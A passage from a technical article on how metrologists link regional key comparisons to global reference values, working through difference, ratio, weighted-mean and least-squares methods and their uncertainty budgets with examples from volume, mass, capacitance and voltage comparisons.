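CENAM reported 5.60 in the global comparison and −7.06 in the APMP one, so h = 12.66. This number is large only because the two pipettes have different volumes. The KCRV is 5.67. Sri Lanka's institute, MUSSD, reported −6.61 in the APMP comparison, and its deviation is:

d = −6.61 + 12.66 − 5.67 = +0.38

The same formula in a different order makes it clearer what the link depends on:

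d(i) = [y(i) − y] + [x − KCRV]

MUSSD's value for the APMP pipette was 0.45 ml higher than CENAM's, and CENAM's value for the pipette in the global comparison was 0.07 ml below the reference value. Each bracket contains two values for the same pipette, so the pipette's volume cancels. CENAM's error also cancels if it was the same in both comparisons.

The link should go through laboratories even when the same object travels twice, as the BIPM's records show. The organizers of the global comparison used three 20-litre pipettes and, according to BIPM's *CCM.FF-K4*, planned to send one on for the regional comparisons. The APMP pipette has the same label, TS 710-04, as one of those three. CENAM and NMIA found −3.29 ml and −3.20 ml for the pipette with this label in the global comparison, and −7.06 ml and −7.13 ml in 2006. If it was the same pipette, it now delivered almost 4 ml less. Anyone comparing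 the APMP results directly with its old reference value would have concluded that the whole region was wrong by nearly 200 parts per million. The linking calculation avoids this mistake because both laboratories observed the change, so it became part of h.

### Ratios instead of differences

The organizers can also multiply by a factor instead of adding an amount. BIPM's *Brief guidelines for linking RMO key comparisons to the CIPM KCRV* (2004) describe this as a simple way to make a link. Each linking laboratory provides the ratio of its two results, and if the ratios are very similar, the linking factor f is their arithmetic mean over N laboratories:

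f = (x₁/y₁ + x₂/y₂ + …) / N

A participant's converted result is f × y(i), and its deviation is f × y(i) − KCRV. If the ratios are less similar, the Consultative Committee can use fewer laboratories, a weighted mean or another method.

A ratio suits relative comparisons, such as those of lamps. For example, the linking laboratory might report 202 candelas for a 200-candela lamp and 303 for a 300-candela lamp, both 1% too high. A regional participant reports 306 for the second lamp, which is 2% too high. Multiplying 306 by the ratio 202/303 gives 204, which is still 2% above the reference value of 200. Adding the difference instead, 202 − 303 = −101, gives 205, which is 2.5% too high.

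A ratio is also the only option when the results have different units, as in the yttrium-88 link, which converts an activity per gram into an equivalent activity. The BIPM calls the factor a coefficient in such cases. *Linking the Results of CIPM and RMO Key Comparisons With Linear Trends* (Zhang, 2010) also associates the ratio method with results that differ in magnitude or physical dimension.

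A difference suits absolute comparisons and quantities that can be zero or change sign. A power meter's error may be a few microwatts per volt-ampere in either direction, so a ratio of two such errors would be meaningless. Dividing CENAM's 5.60 by −7.06 would be meaningless for the same reason. The ratio of the full volumes, 20 005.60/19 992.94, is meaningful, and it gives the same deviations as the difference to within 0.002 ml for every APMP participant, because the two pipettes differ by less than 0.1%.

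### Several linking laboratories

Steele, Wood and Douglas pointed out in *General Linking Methodology with Application to CCT-K3 and EUROMET Project 280* (2001) that a single linking laboratory gives one unambiguous answer, but several make the problem over-determined, because each produces its own linking invariant and these never agree exactly. In the volume comparison, NMIA reported 5.59 and −7.13, a difference of 12.72, while CENAM's difference was 12.66.

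The usual solution is a weighted mean of the differences, with weights of 1/u²(x − y). The APMP report put the correlation coefficient r between a laboratory's two results at 0.8 for both CENAM and NMIA, since each had used the same reference standard and the same instrument both times. For CENAM, this gives:

u²(x − y) = 0.17² + 0.31² − 2 × 0.8 × 0.17 × 0.31 = 0.041

| Linking laboratory | x | u(x) | y | u(y) | h = x − y | u(x − y) | Share of the weight |
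|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CENAM | 5.60 | 0.17 | −7.06 | 0.31 | 12.66 | 0.20 | 32% |
| NMIA | 5.59 | 0.22 | −7.13 | 0.22 | 12.72 | 0.14 | 68% |

The weighted mean is 12.701. NMIA has twice the weight of CENAM, although CENAM had the smaller uncertainty in the global comparison and would have received 63% of the weight if the organizers had used the global uncertainties alone. CENAM's uncertainty nearly doubled in the APMP comparison, so part of its error there must have been new. Even with r = 1, its difference would have a standard uncertainty of 0.14.

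With h = 12.701 and a KCRV of 5.670, each APMP participant's deviation is its result plus 7.031. The last column of the table below gives the deviations that BIPM published, converted from parts per million to millilitres.

| Institute | APMP result y | Linked deviation d | Published deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCL (Hong Kong) | −7.50 | −0.47 | −0.48 |
| KRISS (South Korea) | −7.13 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
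| NIM (China) | −7.02 | +0.01 | +0.02 |
| NMISA (South Africa) | −8.43 | −1.40 | −1.40 |
| NIMT (Thailand) | −9.97 | −2.94 | −2.94 |
| NMIJ (Japan) | −6.90 | +0.13 | +0.12 |
| VMI-STAMEQ (Vietnam) | −7.67 | −0.64 | −0.64 |
| MUSSD (Sri Lanka) | −6.61 | +0.42 | +0.42 |

Only NIMT's deviation is larger than its expanded uncertainty, and it is three times as large. NMISA's deviation of −1.40 ml is the second largest, but the institute had claimed a much larger uncertainty.

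The official report used a different analysis, so the close agreement is partly luck. The organizers of the global comparison calculated a reference value for each of the three pipettes, using the median for two and a weighted mean for the third. A laboratory's official global deviation is the average of its three relative deviations. Cox and Shirono used only TS 710-06, the pipette with the weighted mean, because their formulas assume that the reference value is a weighted mean. With the global results for TS 710-04, the same calculation would give +0.47 for MUSSD and −2.89 for NIMT. This change of 0.05 ml is small compared with the institutes' uncertainties.

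The link also makes it possible to compare two laboratories that never measured the same pipette. NIST reported 5.04 in the global comparison, so the difference between MUSSD and NIST is:

−6.61 + 12.70 − 5.04 = 1.05 ml

The difference between the two institutes slightly exceeds its expanded uncertainty of 0.99 ml, even though each is satisfactory when compared with the reference value. For two APMP participants, the linking invariant cancels, so the difference between them is the difference between their regional results, which is 3.36 ml for MUSSD and NIMT.

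Many reports express the same calculation in deviations instead of results. The organizers first calculate a provisional regional reference value, such as the mean or median, and each participant's deviation from it. Each linking laboratory then has a global deviation D and a regional deviation D′, and the correction is the weighted mean of D − D′. As Thomas describes it, the organizers add this correction to the provisional deviation of every other participant. The choice of provisional value doesn't affect the final deviations if the weights stay the same. A value 10 units higher would lower every regional deviation by 10 and raise the correction by 10.

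Zhang prefers to work with deviations because the two reference values they include also contain information about the other participants. But all the linking laboratories share these reference values, so they only add the same constant to each D − D′. Any difference in the linked results must come from the weights.

The weights can matter a lot. SIM used another 20-litre pipette in its own comparison in 2007 and 2008, with CENAM, Brazil's INMETRO and NIST as linking laboratories. Their differences, calculated from the results BIPM lists for pipette TS 710-05, are 2.28, 2.27 and 1.04 ml, with an arithmetic mean of 1.86 ml. NIST's standard uncertainty in the SIM comparison was 0.59 ml, more than twice that of the other two, so with r = 0.8 for all three laboratories it gets only 6% of the weight. The weighted mean is then 2.20 ml, much closer to the linking invariant of about 2.27 ml that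 corresponds to the published SIM deviations. The two means differ by 17 parts per million of the volume, almost as much as the expanded uncertainty of Argentina's INTI (19 parts per million).

Steele and colleagues proposed selecting a link instead of averaging. They linked two comparisons of the temperature at which mercury exists as solid, liquid and vapour together. Twelve laboratories took part in the global comparison and eleven in the European one, with four in both. Each of those four can be used to produce a complete table of differences between all pairs of laboratories. For each pair, Steele and colleagues would choose the table entry that indicates the closest equivalence, taking account of the difference and its uncertainty. This requires no reference value, which was useful because the global comparison had none. The drawback is that it favours whichever linking laboratory makes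 two institutes look most alike, whereas a weighted mean fixes each linking laboratory's influence without regard to which institutes benefit.

### Generalized least squares

The weighted mean solves a small minimization problem. For any proposed value of h, one can calculate how far it is from each linking laboratory's own value, in units of the standard uncertainty, and add the squares:

S = [(12.66 − h) / 0.20]² + [(12.72 − h) / 0.14]²

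S is smallest at h = 12.70. Generalized least squares extends this to many unknowns and to correlated errors. The BIPM's 2004 guidelines cite a version that Sutton published that year as an example of a more complete linking method.

BIPM's *Linking EUROMET.M.M-K1 and CCM.M−K1* (2007) applies Sutton's method to a European comparison of 1 kg stainless steel standards. Ten institutes each measured two travelling weights, called PTB C and INM 11. The analysis assumes that each result is the sum of the institute's bias D(i), its lasting deviation from the reference value, and the true mass Δ(k) of the weight, apart from random error:

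x(i, k) = D(i) + Δ(k)

This gives 20 equations, one for each result, with 12 unknowns (ten biases and two masses). The equations have no unique solution, even though they outnumber the unknowns. If both masses were 10 micrograms larger and all ten biases 10 micrograms smaller, every equation would fit equally well, so the regional data alone cannot determine the overall level.

The global comparison supplies it. PTB, INRIM and NPL had taken part in CCM.M-K1, with deviations of −1, 0 and +2 micrograms and standard uncertainties of 13, 14 and 16. These provide three more equations, such as D(PTB) = −1, which brings the total to 23. The calculation then looks for the 12 values that minimize:

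S = rᵀ U⁻¹ r

Here r is the list of the 23 residuals, the differences between the measured values and the values the equations predict. U is a 23-by-23 table with the squared standard uncertainties on its diagonal and the covariances everywhere else. If all the covariances were zero, S would be the sum of the squared residuals, each divided by its squared uncertainty, as in the example with h. If two measurements are positively correlated, their residuals increase S by less when they have the same sign than when they have opposite signs, because a shared error could shift both measurements in the same direction.

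The participants provided no information on correlations. Metrologists from NPL and the BIPM discussed the matter, and the analysis uses a correlation coefficient of 0.8 for two results from the same institute and 0.4 for two from different institutes. Results from different institutes are correlated partly because the institutes all trace their kilogram to the BIPM and use the same formula for air density when correcting for buoyancy.

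In the solution, the two weights are 572 micrograms below and 2433 micrograms above 1 kg. Denmark's institute, DFM, had reported −571 and +2444, which are 1 and 11 micrograms higher. These differences average 6 micrograms, but DFM's linked deviation is 9 because of the assumed correlation between institutes. The calculation treats part of the linking laboratories' residuals as an error that everyone shares, and corrects every institute for it. For all seven institutes that took part only in the European comparison, the linked deviation is 2 to 3 micrograms higher than simple subtraction would give. That shift is small compared with their expanded uncertainties, which are between 33 and 43 micrograms, but it shows that an estimated correlation can change the deviations as well as their uncertainties.

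Systematic errors that affect only one laboratory are easier to handle. *Evaluation of Measurement Comparisons Using Generalised Least Squares* (2012) shows that an analyst can ignore them when estimating the laboratories' biases and account for them afterwards by adjusting the uncertainties. Organizers should therefore look most carefully for errors that several participants share, such as errors from a common source of calibration.

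The method's main advantage is that it can handle an irregular comparison without special rules. Each additional transfer standard adds an unknown, and each repeated measurement adds an equation. If the participants form two loops with a different standard in each, their equations contain different masses or volumes, and a laboratory that measured both standards connects the loops. The only requirement is that a chain of measurements joins every laboratory and every standard to a linking laboratory.

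The SIM comparison at 100 ml could have benefited from this. The participants measured glass pycnometers, which are vessels of accurately known volume. One was damaged beyond repair after Peru's INDECOPI had tested it, and another replaced it, so some laboratories measured the original and others the replacement. SIM calculated the degrees of equivalence from only the one pycnometer that every participant had measured. Generalized least squares could have used the others too. CENAM had measured all of them, so its results would have connected the original to the replacement.

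The method's drawbacks are that it requires a covariance for every pair of results and is harder for participants to check than a weighted mean. *Linking an RMO or bilateral comparison to a primary CCPR comparison* (2020), a report from New Zealand's Measurement Standards Laboratory, identifies the sources of correlation to consider in comparisons of light measurements. It uses generalized least squares mainly to simplify the calculation. The report starts from the linking laboratories' global deviations, so its analysis is largely independent of how the committee calculated the original reference value. Weighted least squares is a simpler option that uses the individual uncertainties but no correlations. *LINKING CIPM AND RMO COMPARISONS* (Bodnar and Possolo, 2025) includes a version of this, simplified from Sutton's method, in its overview of linking methods.

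### Keeping the reference value fixed

An analyst could put every result from both comparisons into one least-squares calculation and treat the global reference value (the KCRV) as another unknown. The regional results would then change the KCRV. Zhang objects that this amounts to a completely new analysis and affects already published results. Cox and Shirono concede that the new value might be better because it would use more data, but the Mutual Recognition Arrangement does not allow the change.

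One way to prevent this is to leave the reference value out of the unknowns. The mass comparison did this by using the linking laboratories' deviations from the KCRV as data instead of their original results. But the calculation still produced new deviations for these laboratories. INRIM's went from 0 to +12 micrograms and PTB's from −1 to −6. Under the present rules, the original deviations stand. Cox and Shirono argue that estimating biases this way in effect re-estimates the global value, even if nobody publishes the new one.

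Their alternative is to write the reference value into the equations and then hold it at its published value. Each linking laboratory contributes two residuals:

x − KCRV and y + h − KCRV

The calculation minimizes the same kind of sum as before, with each laboratory's two uncertainties and its correlation coefficient, but only h is free to change. Results from the other regional participants stay out of it. NIMT's large deviation, for example, cannot pull the link towards itself. For one linking laboratory, the solution is:

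h = KCRV − y + r × [u(y) / u(x)] × (x − KCRV)

The first two terms, KCRV − y, would be the linking invariant if the laboratory's global deviation did not help predict its regional result. The last term adds the part of that deviation that the analyst expects to recur. If r = 1 and the two uncertainties are equal, the whole deviation recurs and the formula reduces to h = x − y. With several linking laboratories, the solution is the mean of their values, weighted by 1/[(1 − r²) × u²(y)].

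In the volume comparison, NMIA was 0.08 ml below the KCRV. With r = 0.8 and equal uncertainties, the formula carries over 0.064 of this:

h = 5.67 + 7.13 − 0.064 = 12.736

CENAM's value is 12.628, and the weighted mean of the two values is 12.700. The simpler method gives almost the same result, 12.701, because both laboratories were close to the reference value and their results were strongly correlated.

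### Transfer standards that drift

The calculations so far assume that a transfer standard keeps the same value during a comparison. Many resistors do not, and their values can change steadily over the years that a comparison lasts. If a resistor gains 5 parts per million a year, a laboratory that measures it a year after the others will appear to have an error of that size. Zhang extends the link to such cases. For a given standard, laboratory n's result at time t follows a straight line:

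X(n, t) = α(n) + β × t + error

The slope β is a property of the standard and is the same for every laboratory, while the intercept α(n) differs between laboratories. The reference value also changes with time, but because the lines are parallel, the distance between a laboratory's line and the reference line stays constant. This distance is the laboratory's deviation, and the analyst can link it in the same way as for a stable standard.

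Zhang applied the method to two comparisons of 1-gigaohm resistors, the global CCEM-K2 and the regional SIM.EM-K2. Three resistors travelled in the global comparison, whose reference value was 301.0 parts per million above nominal in late 1998. Two other resistors travelled among the six SIM participants in 2006 and 2007. NIST and Canada's NRC took part in both comparisons. The weighted mean of their global deviations minus their regional deviations was −1.87 parts per million, with a standard uncertainty of 2.86. Adding this mean to a SIM participant's regional deviation gives its deviation from the global reference value.

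The slope in the global comparison depends entirely on NIST, which measured the resistors in seven separate periods while every other laboratory measured them once. If NIST's scale had drifted during those years, the drift would have looked like a change in the resistors. The SIM data are better in this respect because four of the five other laboratories measured the resistors in two separate periods.

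Zhang also treats a laboratory's errors on different resistors as independent, although he acknowledges that some are certainly correlated. This amounts to setting r = 0 for both linking laboratories. If NIST and NRC had the same errors in both comparisons, the true uncertainty of the correction is smaller than 2.86. An analyst who knows the correlations could include them using generalized least squares, with the slope of each resistor as an additional unknown.

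## How the uncertainty of the link builds up

A linked deviation is hard to interpret without its expanded uncertainty. In the 20-litre volume comparison, the result from South Korea's KRISS was 0.10 ml below the KCRV. The expanded uncertainty of its measurement was 0.43 ml, and adding the uncertainties of the link and the reference value brings the deviation's expanded uncertainty to 0.51 ml. How much uncertainty a link adds depends mainly on how consistently the linking laboratories repeated their measurements and how stable the transfer standards were.

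### The terms of the budget

A regional participant's deviation is d = y(i) + h − KCRV, where y(i) is its regional result and h the linking invariant. The rules for combining uncertainties then give:

u²(d) = u²(y(i)) + u²(h) + u²(KCRV) − 2 × u(h, KCRV)

The participant reports its own uncertainty, u(y(i)), which was 0.22 ml for KRISS. The uncertainty of the link, u(h), is 0.115 ml if the organizers use the weighted mean of CENAM's and NMIA's differences with a correlation coefficient r of 0.8. The reference value (KCRV) also comes from measurements and has a standard uncertainty of 0.071 ml. The last term contains the covariance of h and the KCRV, which arises because CENAM and NMIA helped to set the KCRV.

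Suppose that NMIA's global result x was too high because of an error that did not recur in the APMP comparison. The linking invariant h = x − y is then too high, and so is the KCRV, by an amount that depends on NMIA's weight in it. The formula for d adds h and subtracts the KCRV, so part of the error cancels. If none of the linking laboratories' errors recur and the KCRV is a weighted mean of independent results, the covariance equals u²(KCRV), and the budget becomes:

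u²(d) = u²(y(i)) + u²(h) − u²(KCRV)

When errors do recur, the covariance is smaller and can be negative. With r = 0.8, an error that raised CENAM's global result by 0.17 ml would on average raise its APMP result by 0.25 ml, because CENAM's uncertainty was larger there. CENAM's h would therefore fall by 0.08 ml while the KCRV rose. In this comparison, CENAM's negative contribution to the covariance almost cancels NMIA's positive one.

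For KRISS, only the first three terms therefore matter, and they are 0.0484, 0.0131 and 0.0050 ml². Their sum is about 0.067 ml², and its square root is 0.258 ml. Multiplying this by 1.96, the coverage factor that Cox and Shirono use, gives 0.51 ml. If KRISS had measured the global pipette with the same uncertainty but without contributing to the KCRV, the result would have been 0.45 ml.

The link adds almost nothing to the uncertainty of less accurate laboratories. South Africa's NMISA claimed a standard uncertainty of 1.00 ml, or 1.96 ml expanded, which the link and the KCRV together raise to 1.98 ml.

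The linking invariant and its uncertainty cancel when two APMP participants are compared with each other. KRISS and Sri Lanka's MUSSD differ by 0.52 ml, with an expanded uncertainty of 0.78 ml that comes entirely from their two measurements.

### Why repeated errors cancel

A linking laboratory's result can be split into the true value of the transfer standard, an error c that is the same in both comparisons, and an error e that is new each time:

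x = V₁ + c + e₁

y = V₂ + c + e₂

h = x − y = (V₁ − V₂) + e₁ − e₂

The repeated error c drops out, however large it is. It might come from a miscalibrated thermometer or reference weight that the laboratory used on both occasions. Only the new errors contribute to the uncertainty of the link:

u²(h) = u²(e₁) + u²(e₂)

NMIA had a standard uncertainty of 0.22 ml in both comparisons. If r = 0.8, about 0.20 ml of this came from errors repeated in both comparisons and 0.10 ml from errors new to each (the squares of the two parts add up to the square of the total). The repeated errors cancel in the difference between NMIA's two results, which therefore has a standard uncertainty of 0.14 ml, less than that of either result.

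For a laboratory with the same uncertainty u both times, the general formula is:

u(x − y) = u × √(2 × (1 − r))

At r = 0.5, the difference is exactly as uncertain as a single result. At lower values of r, linking through the laboratory adds more uncertainty than one of its measurements has.

Transfer standards contribute as well, since V₁ and V₂ have to be the values that the other participants measured. If a standard changes after the linking laboratory has returned it, h no longer fits the later participants. Delahaye and Witt (2002), in *Linking the Results of Key Comparison CCEM-K4 with the 10 pF Results*, include this effect when they link a European comparison of capacitance standards to the global one. For each linking laboratory, they calculate:

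u²(x − y) = t₁² + t₂² + 2 × q²

Here t₁ and t₂ are the uncertainties due to the transfer standards in the two comparisons, and q is the laboratory's imperfect reproducibility, or how much its measurements may have varied over the whole period. q counts twice because the laboratory measured twice.

An unstable regional standard affects a participant through both the link and the participant's own measurement, so Delahaye and Witt also add the European transfer uncertainty to each participant's budget. The volume calculation above has no such term. If the APMP pipette's volume had varied between laboratories with a standard deviation of 0.1 ml, KRISS's expanded uncertainty would have been 0.56 ml instead of 0.51 ml.

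Organizers can include this term only if they can estimate it. In length metrology they often can't, which is one reason BIPM guidance for that field advises against strict numerical linking in most cases.

### What correlation and additional laboratories are worth

The volume data show how much the result depends on the correlation coefficient and the choice of linking laboratories. All figures in the table are for KRISS, in millilitres.

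| Linking laboratories | r | u(h) | Expanded uncertainty of d |
|---|---|---|---|
| CENAM and NMIA | 0.8 | 0.115 | 0.51 |
| CENAM and NMIA | 0 | 0.23 | 0.61 |
| CENAM only | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.62 |
| NMIA only | 0.8 | 0.14 | 0.52 |

The uncertainty of the link doubles if we assume no correlation. Linking through CENAM alone has about the same effect on KRISS's result. But linking through NMIA alone is almost as precise as linking through both laboratories, so CENAM is mainly useful as a check on whether NMIA's scale has shifted.

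Setting r to zero when nobody knows its value usually gives a larger uncertainty, which may seem cautious but also makes real discrepancies harder to see. With r = 0.8, the difference between MUSSD and NIST slightly exceeds its expanded uncertainty. With r = 0, the difference is 1.04 ml and its expanded uncertainty is 1.07 ml, so the same measurements pass. Whether they pass therefore depends on r, which describes the work of CENAM and NMIA rather than that of MUSSD or NIST.

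Additional linking laboratories reduce the uncertainty in the same way as repeated measurements do. If n laboratories have equally uncertain differences whose errors are unrelated, the uncertainty of their mean is u(x − y)/√n. Four laboratories halve it. But if the errors in any two of the differences have a correlation coefficient g, then:

u²(h) = u²(x − y) × [g + (1 − g)/n]

With g = 0.4, four laboratories reduce the uncertainty only to 74% of its value with one laboratory, and adding more can never reduce it below 63%. Such a shared error would arise, for example, if the regional standard changed after all the linking laboratories had measured it early in its tour. Spreading their measurements over the tour would therefore help more than adding another laboratory at the start.

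### Where the correlation coefficient comes from

In its general form, the calculation of r from a laboratory's uncertainty budgets uses u(c), the standard uncertainty of the repeated error:

r = u²(c) / [u(x) × u(y)]

The formula also limits how large r can be, which casts doubt on CENAM's value of 0.8. CENAM's standard uncertainty rose from 0.17 ml in the global comparison to 0.31 ml in the APMP one. An error that was the same size both times can contribute at most 0.17 ml, so r can't exceed 0.17/0.31 = 0.55. A value of 0.8 would require the repeated error to have been larger the second time, for instance because the same instrument had a greater effect on the result.

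With r = 0.55 for CENAM, linking KRISS through CENAM alone would give an expanded uncertainty of 0.68 ml instead of 0.62 ml. With both linking laboratories, the uncertainty stays at 0.51 ml because NMIA has most of the weight. The APMP link therefore doesn't depend much on the questionable value of r for CENAM.

A global comparison of lamps measured their spectral irradiance, the amount of light they deliver at each wavelength, from 250 to 2500 nanometres. Participants had to report correlated and uncorrelated effects separately. Cox and Shirono report that r for one laboratory was about 0.8 at short wavelengths and 0.4 at long ones. If that laboratory served as a link with equal uncertainties in both comparisons, the uncertainty of the difference between its two results would be 0.63 times that of a single result at short wavelengths and 1.10 times at long ones. Using a single value of r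 for all wavelengths would therefore understate the uncertainty at long wavelengths, overstate it at short ones, or both.

For the European comparison of 1 kg standards, EUROMET.M.M-K1, BIPM had to rely on correlations that metrologists had agreed on, 0.8 within an institute and 0.4 between institutes. The published expanded uncertainty for Denmark's DFM is 39 micrograms. A simplified calculation that keeps the 0.8 but ignores correlation between institutes also gives 39. Assuming that the linking laboratories' errors are also unrelated between the two comparisons raises the result to about 44. The experts' choice of 0.8 therefore lowers DFM's uncertainty by about a tenth.

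The correlation of 0.4 between institutes matters less for the uncertainty of the link. If the shared effects behind it caused the same error in both comparisons, that error cancels in each linking laboratory's difference.

In a comparison of accelerometers, which measure vibration, the analysts had no information on correlations and treated the data as uncorrelated. Cox and Shirono think this is quite common, although the uncertainty budgets that could be used to calculate r are often available. They base this on literature searches and don't give a count, so it is unclear how many published links have a larger uncertainty than necessary.

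Some regional participants take their values from a linking laboratory and so share its errors. In its 2004 guidelines, BIPM asks analysts to account for these shared errors and for the correlation between laboratories that depend on the same source. The budget at the start of this section assumes that y(i) is independent of both h and the KCRV. It therefore tends to overstate the uncertainty slightly for participants that depend on a linking laboratory, because part of their error is also in the KCRV and cancels.

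Tracking all this by hand is laborious. *Digital Representation of Measurement Uncertainty* uses the linking of comparisons as a case study for digital calibration certificates, which would list the separate components of each uncertainty. If these records accompanied the measurement results, an analyst could see which components two results share without having to ask the laboratories years later.

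### Two links compared

For EUROMET.EM-K4, the European capacitance comparison that Delahaye and Witt linked, the organizers got the missing information by asking for it. Participants measured 10-picofarad standards between 1995 and 1998, and the global comparison, CCEM-K4, ran from 1996 to 1999. Seven laboratories took part in both. The French one asked the organizers not to use its results for the link, and in 2001 the other six supplied estimates of their own reproducibility.

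The table gives the expanded values in parts per million of the capacitance.

| Linking laboratory | Transfer, global | Transfer, European | Reproducibility | Combined | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST (United States) | 0.020 | 0.056 | 0.006 | 0.060 | 45% |
| CSIRO-NML (Australia) | 0.040 | 0.080 | 0.010 | 0.090 | 20% |
| BIPM | 0.040 | 0.080 | 0.050 | 0.114 | 13% |
| PTB (Germany) | 0.040 | 0.056 | 0.066 | 0.116 | 12% |
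| NPL (United Kingdom) | 0.040 | 0.020 | 0.084 | 0.126 | 10% |
| NMi (Netherlands) | 0.040 | 0.080 | 0.400 | 0.572 | 0.5% |

The resulting correction is 0.007 parts per million, with a standard uncertainty of 0.020 and an expanded uncertainty of 0.040. (Delahaye and Witt's calculation shows that the 0.020 is the standard uncertainty, although Thomas calls it the expanded one.) Of the ten institutes that took part only in the European comparison, the most accurate was CMI in the Czech Republic, with a measurement uncertainty of 0.400. The link raised its final expanded uncertainty from about 0.410 to 0.412.

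NIST and CSIRO-NML together carry 65% of the weight, and almost all of their uncertainty comes from the transfer standards. This makes the link fairly insensitive to the laboratories' estimates of their own variation. If all six laboratories had underestimated their variation by a factor of two, the expanded uncertainty of the link would be 0.047 instead of 0.040. Adding each laboratory's full uncertainties from both comparisons, which ignores the repeated errors, would have given roughly 0.053.

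Delahaye and Witt assume that a laboratory's transfer uncertainty falls with the square root of the number of times it took part. The figure of 0.056 for NIST and PTB in the European comparison corresponds to two rounds of measurements, since a single round gives 0.080. If a linking laboratory's measurements are very reproducible, asking it to measure the standard twice is a simple way to strengthen the link.

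Asia-Pacific's link to the same global comparison used only three laboratories, NMIA, NIM and VNIIM. BIPM's 2017 summary of the CCEM-K4 comparisons gives this link a standard uncertainty of 0.017 parts per million, slightly lower than that of Europe's link, which used six laboratories. According to the BIPM database, Europe is repeating its comparison, with measurements in 2025 and 2026, and will link it to the global round CCEM-K4.2017.

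The link adds much more to participants' uncertainties in the 10-volt comparison EUROMET.EM.BIPM-K11. *Comparison of 10 V Electronic Voltage Standards* (Liefrink, Dierikx and colleagues, 2002) reports the results for four travelling standards. The global counterpart is a permanent BIPM comparison, whose reference value is the BIPM's own voltage, with an expanded uncertainty of 0.2 microvolts (µV). The link uses four participants with their own Josephson standards: the BIPM itself, BEV in Austria, SMU in Slovakia and METAS in Switzerland (BIPM, 2019).

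For each of these, the calculation adds the squares of its full uncertainties in both comparisons. Nothing cancels, so this is equivalent to assuming r = 0. The BIPM's estimate, for example, has an expanded uncertainty of:

√(0.20² + 0.40²) = 0.45 µV

The weighted mean of the four estimates has an expanded uncertainty of 0.283 µV, which is more than the reference value's uncertainty of 0.2 µV and about four times the size of the correction, −0.075 µV. Linking raised the expanded uncertainty for Germany's PTB from 0.39 µV relative to the European reference value to 0.49 µV relative to the global one. METAS, which had also compared its standard directly with the BIPM, had an expanded uncertainty of 0.28 µV from that comparison and 0.49 µV through the European one.

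The voltage link has the smaller uncertainty as a fraction of the quantity measured. Its 0.283 µV in 10 volts is 0.028 parts per million, compared with 0.040 for the capacitance link. It still makes up a larger share of the uncertainty in the linked results, because the European laboratories could measure voltage so well. In the capacitance comparison, most participants' own measurements were by far the largest source of uncertainty.

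Asking the four laboratories for reproducibility estimates might not have improved the voltage link much. Eleven participants in the European comparison reported expanded uncertainties between 0.41 and 0.45 µV before the link, even though they realize the volt independently. This similarity suggests that most of the uncertainty came from the travelling standards, whose contribution does not repeat from one comparison to the next. More stable standards or more linking laboratories would probably have helped more.

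The link uncertainty of 0.283 µV may be slightly too small. In the permanent comparison, each of the four laboratories' uncertainties includes the uncertainty of the same reference value. The weighted mean averages this shared error down as if it were four independent errors. Counting it once would give a link uncertainty of about 0.33 µV.

### Chains of comparisons

A laboratory can also reach the global reference value through more than one link. Suppose that laboratory N takes part in a national comparison with reference laboratory B, that B also takes part in a regional comparison, and that laboratory A links the regional comparison to the global one. N's deviation from the KCRV is then:

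d(N) = [N − B₁] + [B₂ − A₁] + [A₂ − KCRV]

B₁ and B₂ are B's results in the national and regional comparisons, and A₁ and A₂ are A's results in the regional and global ones. Each bracket compares two values for the same object. Rearranged, the formula contains one linking invariant for each step, h₁ = B₂ − B₁ and h₂ = A₂ − A₁. If all the errors are independent, and A's part in setting the KCRV is ignored, the uncertainties add in quadrature:

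u²(d) = u²(N) + u²(h₁) + u²(h₂) + u²(KCRV)

The uncertainty from a chain of equally good links grows only with the square root of the number of links. If KRISS had needed four links as good as the one in the volume comparison, its expanded uncertainty would have been 0.64 ml instead of 0.51 ml. Keeping a laboratory's scale stable at every link is the larger practical difficulty with a long chain.

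In 2005, Lithuania's VMT/PFI compared its 10-volt standard with that of DFM in Denmark, which had taken part in the European comparison. The chain therefore runs from VMT/PFI to DFM, from DFM to the European reference value, and from there to the BIPM. The expanded uncertainties of the three steps are 0.30, 0.41 and 0.283 µV:

√(0.30² + 0.41² + 0.283²) = 0.58 µV

This is the value the BIPM published. If VMT/PFI and DFM had made a perfect comparison, the uncertainty would still have been 0.50 µV. Similarly, Mexico's CENAM compared its standard with NIST's to within 0.043 µV, but its expanded uncertainty relative to the BIPM is 0.28 µV, the same as NIST's. Organizers who want to improve a chain should therefore start with its least certain step.

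*Linking results of RMO comparisons and inter-laboratory comparisons for AD/DC voltage transfer* (Velychko and Gordiyenko, 2019) extends such a chain to calibration laboratories within Ukraine. These laboratories determined how an instrument's response to alternating voltage differs from its response to direct voltage. The reference laboratory was Ukraine's national institute, UMTS, which had taken part in a supplementary comparison with Russia's VNIIM. VNIIM links that comparison to a COOMET key comparison. The chain ends at the regional reference value, so connecting it to the global reference value would need another link.

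At 1 kilohertz, one of the Ukrainian laboratories, Lab 3, was 6.20 microvolts per volt (µV/V) above the national reference value. The corrections for the two links are −2.00 and −0.60, which leaves a deviation of 3.60 from the regional reference value. The uncertainties of the three steps combine to:

√(6.10² + 4.10² + 1.79²) = 7.56 µV/V

Lab 3 can also be linked by a shorter route, directly through UMTS, which took part in the COOMET key comparison too. UMTS matched the regional reference value exactly, with an expanded uncertainty of 4.04 µV/V. This route gives Lab 3 a deviation of 6.20 µV/V with an uncertainty of 7.32 µV/V. The deviations from the two routes differ by 2.60 µV/V, so a laboratory's linked result can depend on the route, although here the difference is well within the uncertainties.

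Both routes start from the same national measurement, so averaging them would not reduce that measurement's expanded uncertainty of 6.10 µV/V. Even if all other errors were independent, the mean would have an expanded uncertainty of about 6.8 µV/V, compared with about 5.3 µV/V if the two routes' errors were fully independent.

The opposite happens if one laboratory provides two successive links. Suppose that laboratory A takes part in the national, regional and global comparisons, with results A₁, A₂ and A₃. The two linking invariants add up to:

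(A₂ − A₁) + (A₃ − A₂) = A₃ − A₁

A's regional result cancels, so its error should not count at all. An analyst who treats the two links as independent counts it twice. If A is as reproducible as NMIA, with a new error of about 0.10 ml in each measurement, adding the links in quadrature gives 0.20 ml instead of the correct 0.14 ml. The cancellation is complete only if both links use the same regional result. If A measured two different regional standards, the new errors in those measurements remain.

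The analyst therefore has to follow each laboratory's results through the whole chain before combining any uncertainties. If the same laboratory appears in successive links, simply adding the links' uncertainties gives too large a total. Averaging parallel routes that share a laboratory makes the result look more precise than it is.

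## Which calculation to choose, and when the choice changes the verdict

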